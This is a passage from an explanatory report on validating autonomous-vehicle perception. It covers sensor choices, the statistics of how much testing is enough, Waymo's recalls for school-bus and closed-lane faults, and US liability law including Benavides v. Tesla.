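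To test the fallback, a team can cover or blind a camera at a known moment on a track, including on a bend and with another vehicle close behind. Stopping in a traffic lane in fog can itself cause a crash, so the test has to record whether the car stops and where. The team should also trigger false alarms on a clear road to check that the car responds to them safely.

Some vehicles cannot hand control to a driver. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with Cybercabs that have no conventional steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Such a car depends entirely on its software because it cannot fall back on alerting a driver.

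### Cameras alone, or radar and lidar as well

Tesla relies on cameras, and the nine crashes have renewed a dispute over whether that is enough. CleanTechnica's *NHTSA Elevates Tesla FSD Probe To Engineering Analysis* (2026) summarises critics' argument that sun, fog, snow or spray from a lorry can blind every camera at once. Radar is an obvious addition because its much longer waves pass through fog and dust more easily, and sunlight does not dazzle it. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but fog and heavy rain scatter its pulses. A second kind of sensor also makes a disagreement monitor possible, which could slow the car when radar detects a large object ahead but the camera shows an empty road.

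Supporters of using only cameras can reply that extra sensors cost money and may detect things that are not there, and that better camera processing, such as Tesla's photon-counting technique, can solve the problem. Yatbaz and colleagues note that extra sensors are not always worth their cost if monitoring is their only purpose. Musk's position seems to have been less absolute. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site Electrek, says he wrote privately that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but that no satisfactory radar was available. It also says he overruled engineers who had warned about rain and sunlight.

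Whether another sensor helps depends on how the software combines the sensors' outputs. Suppose that, out of 1,000 obstacles in fog, the camera misses 100 and the radar misses 50.

| Rule for reporting an obstacle | Obstacles missed if the errors are independent |
|---|---|
| Camera alone | 100 |
| Either sensor is enough | 5 |
| Both sensors must agree | 145 |

If the radar misses only obstacles that the camera also misses, the "either sensor" rule still leaves 50 obstacles undetected. The rule also passes on false alarms from both sensors, so a developer may prefer to require that the sensors agree. In the car that crashed at Williston, Tesla required agreement for unclassified objects.

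Two other cases show that more sensors do not guarantee better perception. The Uber car in Tempe had lidar, radar and cameras, but still failed to predict the pedestrian's path in time. In the nuScenes experiment, the detector that missed a road user in 15% of frames used lidar. Neither case shows that radar would be useless in glare or dust, where cameras cannot capture the scene.

The nine Tesla crashes also don't show how many collisions radar would have prevented, because nobody has published a comparison of the same car in the same conditions with and without it. NHTSA asked Tesla for that kind of evidence, including any tests in poor visibility from before and after the company dropped radar in 2021. It also requested everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras. The title suggests support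 for radar, but NHTSA's letter does not include the document's conclusions.

A developer can make the comparison by fitting a test car with all the sensors, recording approaches to the same targets in fog, dust and low sun, and running the recordings through two versions of the software, one that uses radar and one that does not. Each version needs its own training and tuning, or the comparison will favour the one the engineers have worked on longer. The test should also include many hours of ordinary driving, because only that will show how often the car brakes falsely, which was as much a part of the old objection to radar as cost.

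## How much testing is enough, and what must be checked after release

If a detector, its monitor and its fallback all pass their tests, how much that proves depends on how many independent trials they passed and how closely those trials resembled the conditions the system will face after release. Collecting enough trials for statistical confidence usually takes more driving than a developer can do before release, so part of the evidence has to come from the released system.

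### What a clean result proves

Suppose a detector misses a share p of the crossing lorries it meets. If the encounters are independent, the probability that it finds all of the next n lorries is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any miss rate that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and

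p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a system with no misses in n test encounters has a miss rate below 3/n, with 95% confidence. A thousand encounters without a miss therefore put the rate below 0.3%. To support a limit of one miss in 100,000 encounters, a team needs about 300,000 without a miss.

A good system can fail such a test through bad luck. The table compares a plan that allows no misses with a longer one that allows two. Under both plans, a system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing.

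| True miss rate | Passes with no misses in 300,000 | Passes with at most two misses in 630,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (the limit) | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 22% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 74% | 97% |

A system twice as good as the limit would probably fail either test. A developer who can run only the shorter test needs a system about ten times better than the limit to have a reasonable chance of passing.

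The worked example in ISO 21448 rests on similar assumptions. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, it assumes that the expected number of events is proportional to the distance driven and that events are independent. Real triggering conditions often violate the first assumption. A fault that occurs only in low sun on a wet road may appear mostly in a few weeks of winter, so a summer of driving without it is weak evidence that the system is free of it.

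### RAND's 275 million miles and today's fleets

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate needs nearly a hundred deaths.

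The distances driven in test programmes are far shorter than these. According to the California State Assembly, companies with permits drove just over 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them driverless. At that pace, the companies together would take about 30 years to drive 275 million miles.

Commercial service adds miles much faster. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (October 2025) put Waymo's total at 100 million miles by July 2025, growing by about two million a week. At that pace, the total would reach about 240 million by December 2026. The fleet has since grown, so Waymo has probably come close to RAND's figure or passed it.

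That total would satisfy RAND's condition only if nobody had died in any crash involving the cars, including crashes that other drivers caused, because the human rate counts those deaths too. Waymo has also changed its software repeatedly while reaching that total, and its cars drive in metropolitan areas, whereas the national death rate includes rural roads.

Serious crashes are more common than deaths, so they provide evidence about safety sooner. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same distance and the fleet had 5. The 95% upper confidence limit for a count of 5 is about 10.5, so even at that limit the reduction would be nearly 90%. With numbers like these, chance is a smaller concern than whether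 the human drivers in the comparison faced the same roads, hours and weather.

A system can also have a low overall crash rate and still fail repeatedly in one rare situation. While Waymo was accumulating these miles, some of its cars drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The company reported no collisions from this fault, so the crash rate did not reflect it.

### Why 300,000 frames may be only 1,000 trials

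A team could collect 300,000 images of lorries in under nine hours by filming at ten frames a second, but, as in Patel and Jung's lidar recordings, neighbouring frames are not independent trials. A common correction is

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of frames, m is the number in each approach, and ρ is the correlation between results within an approach, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same). Suppose the 300,000 frames come from 1,000 approaches of 30 seconds each, and ρ is 0.9. The effective number is then about 1,110, and a clean result supports a miss rate below 1 in 370 instead of 1 in 100,000. The correction is only approximate when there are no misses at all, and it is safer to count each approach once.

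Even separate approaches may not be independent. If all 1,000 used the same white trailer on the same track, they are good evidence about that trailer but weak evidence about others.

The trials also have to include the hazard being tested. Uber's cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, but perhaps few or none of those drives included someone crossing the road with a bicycle at night. Only drives with such a crossing tested how the car handled one, so the risk can't be estimated by counting all 50,000 as trials without a failure, which would put it below 1 in 16,000 per drive.

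### Testing rare conditions more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by running rare, dangerous conditions more often than they occur on the road, then giving each result less weight. The estimated miss rate is

(1/n) × Σ fᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here fᵢ is 1 if test i ended in a miss and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the share of road encounters that happen in condition x, and q(x) is the share of tests run in condition x. The table applies the formula to 100,000 independent tests with invented results.

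| Condition | Share on the road (p) | Share of tests (q) | Weight (p/q) | Misses | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 9 | 9.8 |
| Rain | 1.9% | 5% | 0.38 | 20 | 7.6 |
| Low sun on a wet road | 0.1% | 5% | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20.0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | – | 1,029 | 37.4 |

The weighted rate is 37.4 misses per 100,000 encounters, or about 1 in 2,700. Without the weights, the estimate would be far too high, at about 1 in 100. More than half of the estimated misses come from low sun on a wet road, which makes up a thousandth of road encounters. The same number of tests in the natural mix would have included only about 100 such encounters, and the team would have needed about 270,000 tests to get an equally precise estimate.

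Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the nine misses in ordinary conditions. If the team had run only 10% of its tests in those conditions, each miss there would have counted as 9.8 misses, and a single chance result could have changed the estimate substantially.

The estimated miss rate also depends on the assumed road frequencies. If low sun on a wet road accounts for 0.5% of encounters and ordinary conditions for 97.6%, the weighted total rises from 37.4 to 117.4, and the true miss rate is about three times the estimate. The test results would not reveal this error, and running more tests would make the wrong estimate look more precise. A team should measure the frequencies from fleet records, also calculate the miss rate for the highest plausible values, and recalculate it before entering a city with different weather.

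The formula leaves out the risk from any condition that nobody tests, because q = 0 for that condition. The weights also can't correct for unrealistic tests. If the simulated glare is milder than real glare, the miss rate in that row is too low, however accurately the team knows how often glare occurs. Failures found by a search algorithm usually can't be used in the formula, because their q is unknown.

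### Research on reducing test mileage

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reaching the same confidence with less road driving, in research funded by a unit of the car supplier Continental. For each method, they asked whether testers could calculate how much driving it would save, what could invalidate its result, which steps in its argument were missing, and whether it worked on a system whose internals the tester cannot see. Several methods looked promising, but all had substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

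They also found no widely accepted figure for how much driving is enough. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, suggested that a Level 3 system needs about as much road testing as a current Level 2 system, which a driver supervises continuously. That much testing is affordable but hard to justify statistically. An error is more dangerous when nobody is watching the road, so the tolerable error rate should be lower, and demonstrating a lower rate takes more miles. Applying the ISO 21448 calculation to higher levels of automation gives distances that Betschinske and colleagues consider infeasible.

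ISO 21448 also requires the manufacturer to monitor the system in use, which can include checking whether the estimate of remaining risk at release was accurate. The developer should therefore decide before release which later observations would show that the estimate was wrong.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

All of these calculations concern hazards that somebody thought to test. The Good–Turing rule, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking, gives an estimate of how often new kinds will appear:

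probability that the next object is of a new kind ≈ N₁/N

The chance that the next unusual object a fleet logs will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of unusual objects logged so far. If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual objects and 400 of them are of kinds seen only once, that chance is about 4%.

We can see why by removing one object at random from the log. The chance that the rest of the log contains no other object of its kind is 400 in 10,000. The next object on the road has almost the same chance of being a kind that isn't in the log.

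If the fleet drives two million miles a week and meets an unusual object every 1,000 miles, it meets 2,000 a week, and about 80 of those will be of new kinds. Most will probably be harmless. To estimate the danger, the team can check how the system handled each of the 400 one-off objects before it was trained on them. If it missed 40, it will miss about 10% of objects of new kinds, and these misses will make up about 0.4% of all the unusual objects it meets.

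The estimate depends on how people define a kind. If the log groups mattresses and ladders together as "debris", the estimate will understate how often unfamiliar objects will appear. Objects from one event aren't independent, so fifty boxes that fell off the same lorry should count as one entry. The log should also include objects that people found in a random sample of recordings, not only those the detector reported.

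How quickly the share falls also matters. If it was 5% after 5,000 objects and is still 4% after 10,000, the long tail is heavy, and delaying release by another few months will not remove it. The developer then has to rely on the system behaving cautiously around objects it cannot identify.

### Which failures should block a release

A release decision has to consider individual failures as well as these estimates, because an acceptable average does not justify releasing a system with a repeatable failure that could kill someone. The rules in the table are a starting point, which a team should adapt and record before it sees the results.

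| Finding | Suggested decision |
|---|---|
| A repeatable failure in the ODD could kill someone, and no fallback prevents it | Block the release |
| The system fails to meet a validation target | Block the release, make changes and restart the count |
| The system fails only in a condition that it can recognise or avoid in time | Exclude the condition and test the exclusion |
| There are too few clean trials of a serious hazard | Continue with a safety driver or on a closed track |
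| A miss does not change how the vehicle drives | Release, log further cases and look for ones that matter |

Narrowing the ODD is reasonable if the system can detect the new limit, the software enforces it, and the vehicle can respond safely when conditions change during a trip. A ban on freeways easily meets the first two requirements because a map shows where the freeways are. These requirements are harder to meet for a ban on closed lanes, because crews can close a lane at any time, and a car that fails to recognise the closure can't detect that it has left its ODD.

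Flooding is a harder case. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where and when the cars drove. Weather forecasts can support such restrictions, but a blocked drain can also flood a road without warning, so the cars still need to be able to stop at water.

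An exclusion can also apply to certain hours. After Waymo cars illegally passed school buses, the school district in Austin, Texas, asked the company to stop operating near schools when children were arriving and leaving. Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), and said it believed its updated cars handled these situations better than human drivers. That comparison is relevant, but a pause of a few hours a day would have been easy to enforce and would have protected children while the company gathered evidence about the update.

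### Releasing in stages and keeping the right records

Under rules adopted in April 2026, California requires companies to test with a safety driver, and then without one, before applying for commercial deployment. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets the minimum at 50,000 miles per phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, and also requires a safety case. Even if all 50,000 miles were free of failures, they would only support the claim that the system fails no more than once per 17,000 miles. Testing to this minimum can expose a poor system, but RAND's figure is 5,500 times larger, so most of the argument for safety has to come from elsewhere in the safety case.

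Staging matters for software updates as well as new services. Suppose an update introduces a fault that occurs once per 100,000 miles. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would have about 20 failures in the first week. If only 1% of the cars had the update, there would be about one failure every five weeks. But those cars would take 15 weeks to drive 300,000 miles, the failure-free distance needed to rule out a fault of that frequency. A sensible compromise is to start with a small share of the fleet, require a set failure-free distance before each expansion, and keep the old version ready to reinstall.

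Before the software affects any patient, a hospital can run it on real scans without showing doctors the results, then compare its output with the final diagnoses.

The California rules let the state limit fleet size, location, speed or driving in certain weather, and they require companies to report miles travelled, system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. A developer needs more detail than these reports contain. For each unusual event, it should keep the sensor data from before and after, the software version, the monitor's alarms and a record of what the vehicle did. It should also count the times the vehicle handled the same situation correctly, to tell whether a repair has lowered the failure rate. Hard braking alone is a poor trigger for saving data, because a vehicle won't brake for a hazard it doesn't detect.

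### Waymo's closed-lane recalls

Two of Waymo's repairs show why a developer must keep testing after a fix. Both involved faults in the car's decisions, either alone or together with faults in its perception.

On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo attributed the defect to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

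Those causes need different tests. If the car fails to recognise the zone, a tester can vary the cones, signs and lighting and check what the system reports. If the car recognises the zone but gives more weight to something else, a test of the detector alone would miss the fault. The tester has to add a competing hazard, such as a slow lorry in the open lane, and see which way the car goes.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority, and slow the car when it might be in one. But according to Rivers, Waymo cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles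 cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

Waymo then stopped all freeway service and issued a second recall, of 4,488 vehicles. In late November it was still working on a permanent remedy and had received no reports of collisions or injuries from these events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

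The June repair did not end the problem, but it may have made it rarer. At least 13 entries led to the first recall and 11 incidents to the second, but neither count is reported with the number of closures that the cars handled correctly. Suppose the old software entered one closed lane per 2,000 closures. Even if the repair did nothing, the cars would have a 37% chance of getting through the next 2,000 closures without an error. To show with 95% confidence that the new version is better, Waymo would need about 6,000 closures in a row without an error. Waymo could run many of these in a simulator or on a test track, as long as the layouts differ from those that prompted the repair.

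A separate recall on the same day concerned police officers directing traffic. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A single-frame test would not reveal this fault, just as it would not reveal the changing labels in Tempe. The tester needs to have an officer signal the car to stop, drive a van between them, and check that the car keeps waiting.

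### Did the school-bus repair work?

A software update introduced the school-bus fault, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars had long had a feature to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The update, dated 20 August 2025, changed how the cars predicted the movements of other road users. The software then classified some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and they drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

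The system had therefore responded to the bus before making the wrong decision, so a test that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a pass. To catch the fault, a test has to keep the bus in place with its arm out for longer than the car tends to wait, preferably with another priority vehicle behind.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, and Waymo installed the fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then, the cars had received 12 citations for the behaviour. Austin's school district reported five more incidents that November, but some may have involved cars that did not yet have the fix. In an email to Waymo, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked whether the company had developed an appropriate fix and whether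 it planned a recall.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later school bus incidents (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the repair. Opening a query does not mean the agency has found that the repair failed, and it kept the total count confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

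The fact that most incidents came after the repair is weak evidence about how the incident rate changed. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and the query came about 50 weeks later. At a constant weekly rate, about 85% of incidents would have come after the repair. If only just over half did, the weekly rate fell by about 80%. School holidays and the growing fleet complicate the comparison, so NHTSA needs the number of encounters with stopped school buses in each period.

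Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which is encouraging but incomplete evidence. Waymo is cited only if someone sees a violation and reports it, and the first known event in 2025 did not lead to a citation. The later incidents may also have a different cause from the one Waymo repaired, so the repair could have worked as intended while children at bus stops remained at risk.

After a repair, a retest should cover the whole hazard as well as the identified cause. The team can first replay the original failures, then run new variations that the engineers who wrote the repair have not seen. It should also repeat the earlier tests for other hazards, since a change to one part of the software can make a previously harmless feature dangerous. Running the old and new versions on the same recordings is an efficient way to find these side effects, because people can concentrate on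 the moments where the two versions would drive differently. If a different decision would change what happens next, as it would at a school bus, the team has to repeat the case in a simulator or on a track.

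## Who is liable in the United States

NHTSA can investigate a fault like Waymo's and seek a recall, but an injured person who wants compensation usually has to sue. These lawsuits depend mostly on state law, so the same crash can lead to different results in Florida and California. Federal vehicle law does not replace state-law claims, and a maker that meets every federal safety standard can still be liable.

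To hold a company liable, a claimant has to show that the product or the company's conduct fell below a legal standard and that this caused the injury. Failure to test for something is evidence that can help either side, but it does not by itself make the company liable.

### The main claims, applied to a pale trailer

Suppose a camera system misses a pale trailer crossing the road in low sun, the car hits it, and the maker never tested that combination. The table shows what an injured person would have to prove. The definitions, except the one for negligence, follow Florida law as explained in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

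| Claim | What the claimant must show | In the trailer case |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The maker did not take reasonable care | A careful maker would have run this test, found the miss and acted on it |
| Design defect: consumer-expectation test | The car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use | Ordinary drivers would expect the car to brake for a trailer |
| Design defect: risk-utility test | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and the car was not reasonably safe without it | Adding radar, or blocking the feature on roads with crossing traffic, would have been practical |
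| Failure to warn | The warning was inadequate | The driver did not know about the weakness and would have acted differently |
| Punitive damages | Gross negligence or intentional misconduct, by clear and convincing evidence | The maker knew about the miss and kept selling the feature without a remedy |

The jury judges the maker's conduct in a negligence claim but the car itself in a design-defect claim, so a claimant can win the latter even if the maker was careful. Florida lets claimants rely on the consumer-expectation test alone, while many other states require them to show a better design.

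Consumer expectations are hard to establish for a new technology because few drivers know what a camera can detect, so the maker's public statements matter. In 2016 Elon Musk said that Tesla's radar would register something dense ahead, such as a truck crossing the road or an alien spaceship, even if the vision system did not recognise it. A claim like that makes it harder for a company to argue that nobody would expect its car to stop for an object it had not been tested on.

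A failure-to-warn claim depends on what the driver knew. Drivers know that they must watch the road, but they may not know that the camera fails to detect pale trailers in low sun. A maker that never tested the camera in low sun can't write a specific warning about it. In Florida, however, a driver who never read the warning usually can't blame its wording for the crash, unless the maker made the warning hard to find.

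The plaintiffs in *Benavides* also argued that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects. The judge rejected this argument because a manufacturing defect means that one car differs from its intended design. A missed trailer would rarely qualify, since every car with the same hardware and software would probably miss it.

### When a missing test counts against the maker

In a negligence case, much depends on whether the maker could have foreseen the hazard and afforded the test. Judge Learned Hand expressed this trade-off as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

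B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose that testing for the trailer and fixing the fault would cost $10 million and prevent two deaths over the life of the fleet. At $13 million per death, roughly the value the US transport department uses, the benefit is $26 million, so leaving out the work is negligent. If the work would prevent only 0.1 deaths on average, the benefit is $1.3 million, and the maker could reasonably spend the money on a more common hazard. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, but the lawyers argue about the same quantities.

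Hindsight makes the cost of preventing a crash look too low. The claimant can point to one missing test that would have taken a day, but before the crash the maker faced a long list of equally plausible tests, such as the 1,024 combinations in the earlier test matrix. A fair comparison uses the cost of a test programme that would have included this case. That argument helps a maker whose car failed on a bizarre combination of objects and weather, but it does little for one whose car missed a crossing trailer, because the Williston crash made that hazard public in 2016.

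Not having run a test can also help a company defend against punitive damages, because it did not knowingly ignore a failure it never saw. But if emails show that engineers proposed the test and managers refused because they feared the result, a jury could treat the refusal as conscious disregard. A maker's record is worst if a test revealed the failure and the maker released the system with no fix, restriction or warning.

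Following industry practice helps a defendant but doesn't rule out liability. In Florida, it is only evidence that a product was not defective. By contrast, Florida law presumes that a product is not defective if it complies with the applicable government regulations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. That presumption is of little use where no regulation covers the failure.

### Benavides v. Tesla: the 2019 crash

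On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The cruise control would not exceed 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. The car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake. About a minute later, after he had dropped his phone and bent down to find it, the car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

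The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It gave no audible warning and did not brake, and Autopilot shut off about 1.65 seconds before impact. According to one expert for the claimants, the car detected the stop sign from 61 metres away. At 62 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 55 metres, so immediate hard braking could have prevented the crash or made it much less severe.

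Tesla said it had designed the warning and braking systems for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a stationary one. The claimants' other expert, Alan Moore, thought the Tahoe's orientation, the lighting and the car's speed were among the likely reasons the systems did not respond. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled Autopilot's braking, but agreed that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree.

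### What the June 2025 ruling left to the jury

Before the trial, Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to dismiss the case. She had to decide only whether a reasonable jury could find for the claimants. On 26 June 2025 she allowed the design-defect and failure-to-warn claims to proceed but dismissed the claims for manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation.

One alleged defect was that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot outside its operational design domain (ODD). According to the manual, Autosteer, the steering function, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but McGee was able to use it on an undivided country road with cross traffic. The claimants had strong evidence that Tesla could have prevented this. The car could identify its location and the class of road, and Tesla's own expert admitted that the company could have restricted Autopilot. General Motors already restricted its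 comparable system, Super Cruise. The NTSB had recommended such limits to Tesla and five other carmakers after the Williston crash.

Mary Cummings, an expert on autonomous systems who testified for the claimants, connected this to the training data. She said that Tesla labelled only barriers on or near freeways and highways for the vision system to recognise, so it was letting drivers use Autopilot where it had not adequately labelled the obstacles. On this theory, the claimants could argue that Tesla should have switched the feature off on roads it had not prepared the system for, without having to prove that it should have tested parked cars at every rural junction.

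Tesla replied that Autopilot is a Level 2 system and that, under industry guidance, the driver decides when and where to use such a system. It also called Super Cruise a poor comparison because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel and so needed stricter safeguards. The judge left that comparison to the jury. The ruling suggests that a limit stated only in a manual gives a maker little protection, and may even help the claimant show that the maker knew where its system was unreliable.

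The jury could also consider whether Tesla's driver monitoring was too weak. The car measured attention by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. It had locked McGee out of Autopilot 23 times in three months for inattention, but he could restore access by shifting into park and back into drive.

Tesla's best argument was about causation. The claimants' experts conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, that other drivers had run the same stop sign without it, and that a location limit would not have stopped him from accelerating. Cummings knew of no study showing that Tesla drivers using Autopilot reached for dropped objects more often than other drivers. But the claimants only had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial cause of the crash. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid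 crashes, though he also said he knew he was responsible for driving. A jury could conclude that he would have paid more attention without Autopilot.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the claimants, 67% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025). WSHB, a law firm that represents defendants, attributes the size of the punitive award partly to evidence about how Tesla marketed Autopilot.

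Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that the car was not defective, that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that Tesla had given extensive warnings. It also said the jury should not have heard evidence including Musk's statements, dissimilar accidents and Tesla's handling of the crash data. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

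Tesla's appeal is pending before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026, several business groups filed the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) in support of Tesla. They argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented this crash, and that a Florida statute requires the court to judge a 2019 car by the technology of its time. They also argue that ordinary consumers would not have expected a car to take back control from a driver who was steering and accelerating, and that braking for objects outside the lane could cause more false braking and rear-end collisions. They warn that makers may leave out all safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for leaving out others.

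The warning about false braking is reasonable, since setting any detection threshold involves the same trade-off, but it does not apply to a location limit. Such a limit needs no better detector, and General Motors already had one. The business groups answer that location limits were not standard in 2019, which is a fair point about what consumers expected, because few buyers would have thought about the question. The concern about innovation also applies less to a location limit, because a maker can still sell the feature for the roads it was designed for.

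Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, challenges only the punitive damages. It argues that Florida law bars them if a manufacturer complied with industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, or was less to blame than someone else, and that Tesla met all three conditions. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They want the court to reverse the judgment or, if it upholds liability, to remove the punitive damages or limit them to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The table shows what Tesla would owe if the compensatory award stayed the same.

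| Result on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| The award stands | $200 million | $243 million |
| Three times Tesla's compensatory share | $128 million | $170 million |
| Equal to that share, the most Tesla says the Constitution allows | $43 million | $85 million |
| None | $0 | $43 million |

### Banner v. Tesla and what the maker knew

Tesla and its supporters rely heavily on an earlier Florida case. Jeremy Banner died in 2019 when his Tesla hit a semitrailer in Delray Beach. His estate sued for strict liability and negligence, then asked to add a claim for punitive damages (WUWF, 2025).

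The trial judge allowed it in November 2023. He said a jury could find that Tesla, through its chief executive and engineers, was "acutely aware" that Autopilot failed to detect cross traffic. Tesla had made no change to address the danger in the nearly three years between the Williston crash and Banner's, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). Tesla had stressed Banner's expertise. He was a software engineer who repaired his own vehicles, according to Hall Approved's *Florida District Courts of Appeal, 2025*.

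A Florida appeals court reversed the decision in February 2025. Florida allows punitive damages in a car-defect case only if the defendant showed a reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. The court found no evidence that Tesla knew, or should have known, that its driver-assistance features were likely to cause death or serious injury. It described Autopilot as state of the art and said a jury could not punish Tesla for leaving out technology that nobody had built yet and Tesla had never advertised.

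Judge Bloom declined to follow that decision in *Benavides*. She said *Banner* was at an earlier stage, and that its record apparently lacked evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other makers could avoid it, or that Tesla could cure it. The two decisions are compatible if solving a perception problem is treated differently from restricting where a feature can be used. Reliable detection of crossing lorries may not have existed in 2019, but location limits did. Still, the trial judge in *Banner* had pointed to evidence that Tesla knew about the problem, so the records may not be as different as Judge Bloom suggested. The Eleventh Circuit may have to decide how much that matters.

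Settlements have kept many similar disputes from reaching a verdict. In September 2026 Tesla settled a case about a Model S driver who died when the car hit a fire engine in California, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Tesla has also won at trial, in an earlier case where the driver had been drinking and the jury did not blame the company, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

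### Test records as evidence

A test report can become evidence years after an engineer writes it. In *Benavides*, Tesla's expert ran three sets of crash tests. The judge excluded the first, which showed warnings and braking in daylight. She admitted the other two, a night demonstration with vehicles seen from the side and a night reconstruction of the crash. A maker that has tested only in easy conditions may therefore have no results it can show a jury if a crash happens in difficult ones.

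Claimants also have to connect a gap in testing to the harm. Moore wanted to tell the jury that Autopilot was dangerous because Tesla called it "beta" software. The judge excluded that opinion because Moore had not explained what Tesla meant by the word or why it implied greater risk. A claimant in a case involving a pale trailer would likewise need to do more than call the software "untested". An expert could run the missing test on the same software version, show that the car fails, and identify a practical fix.

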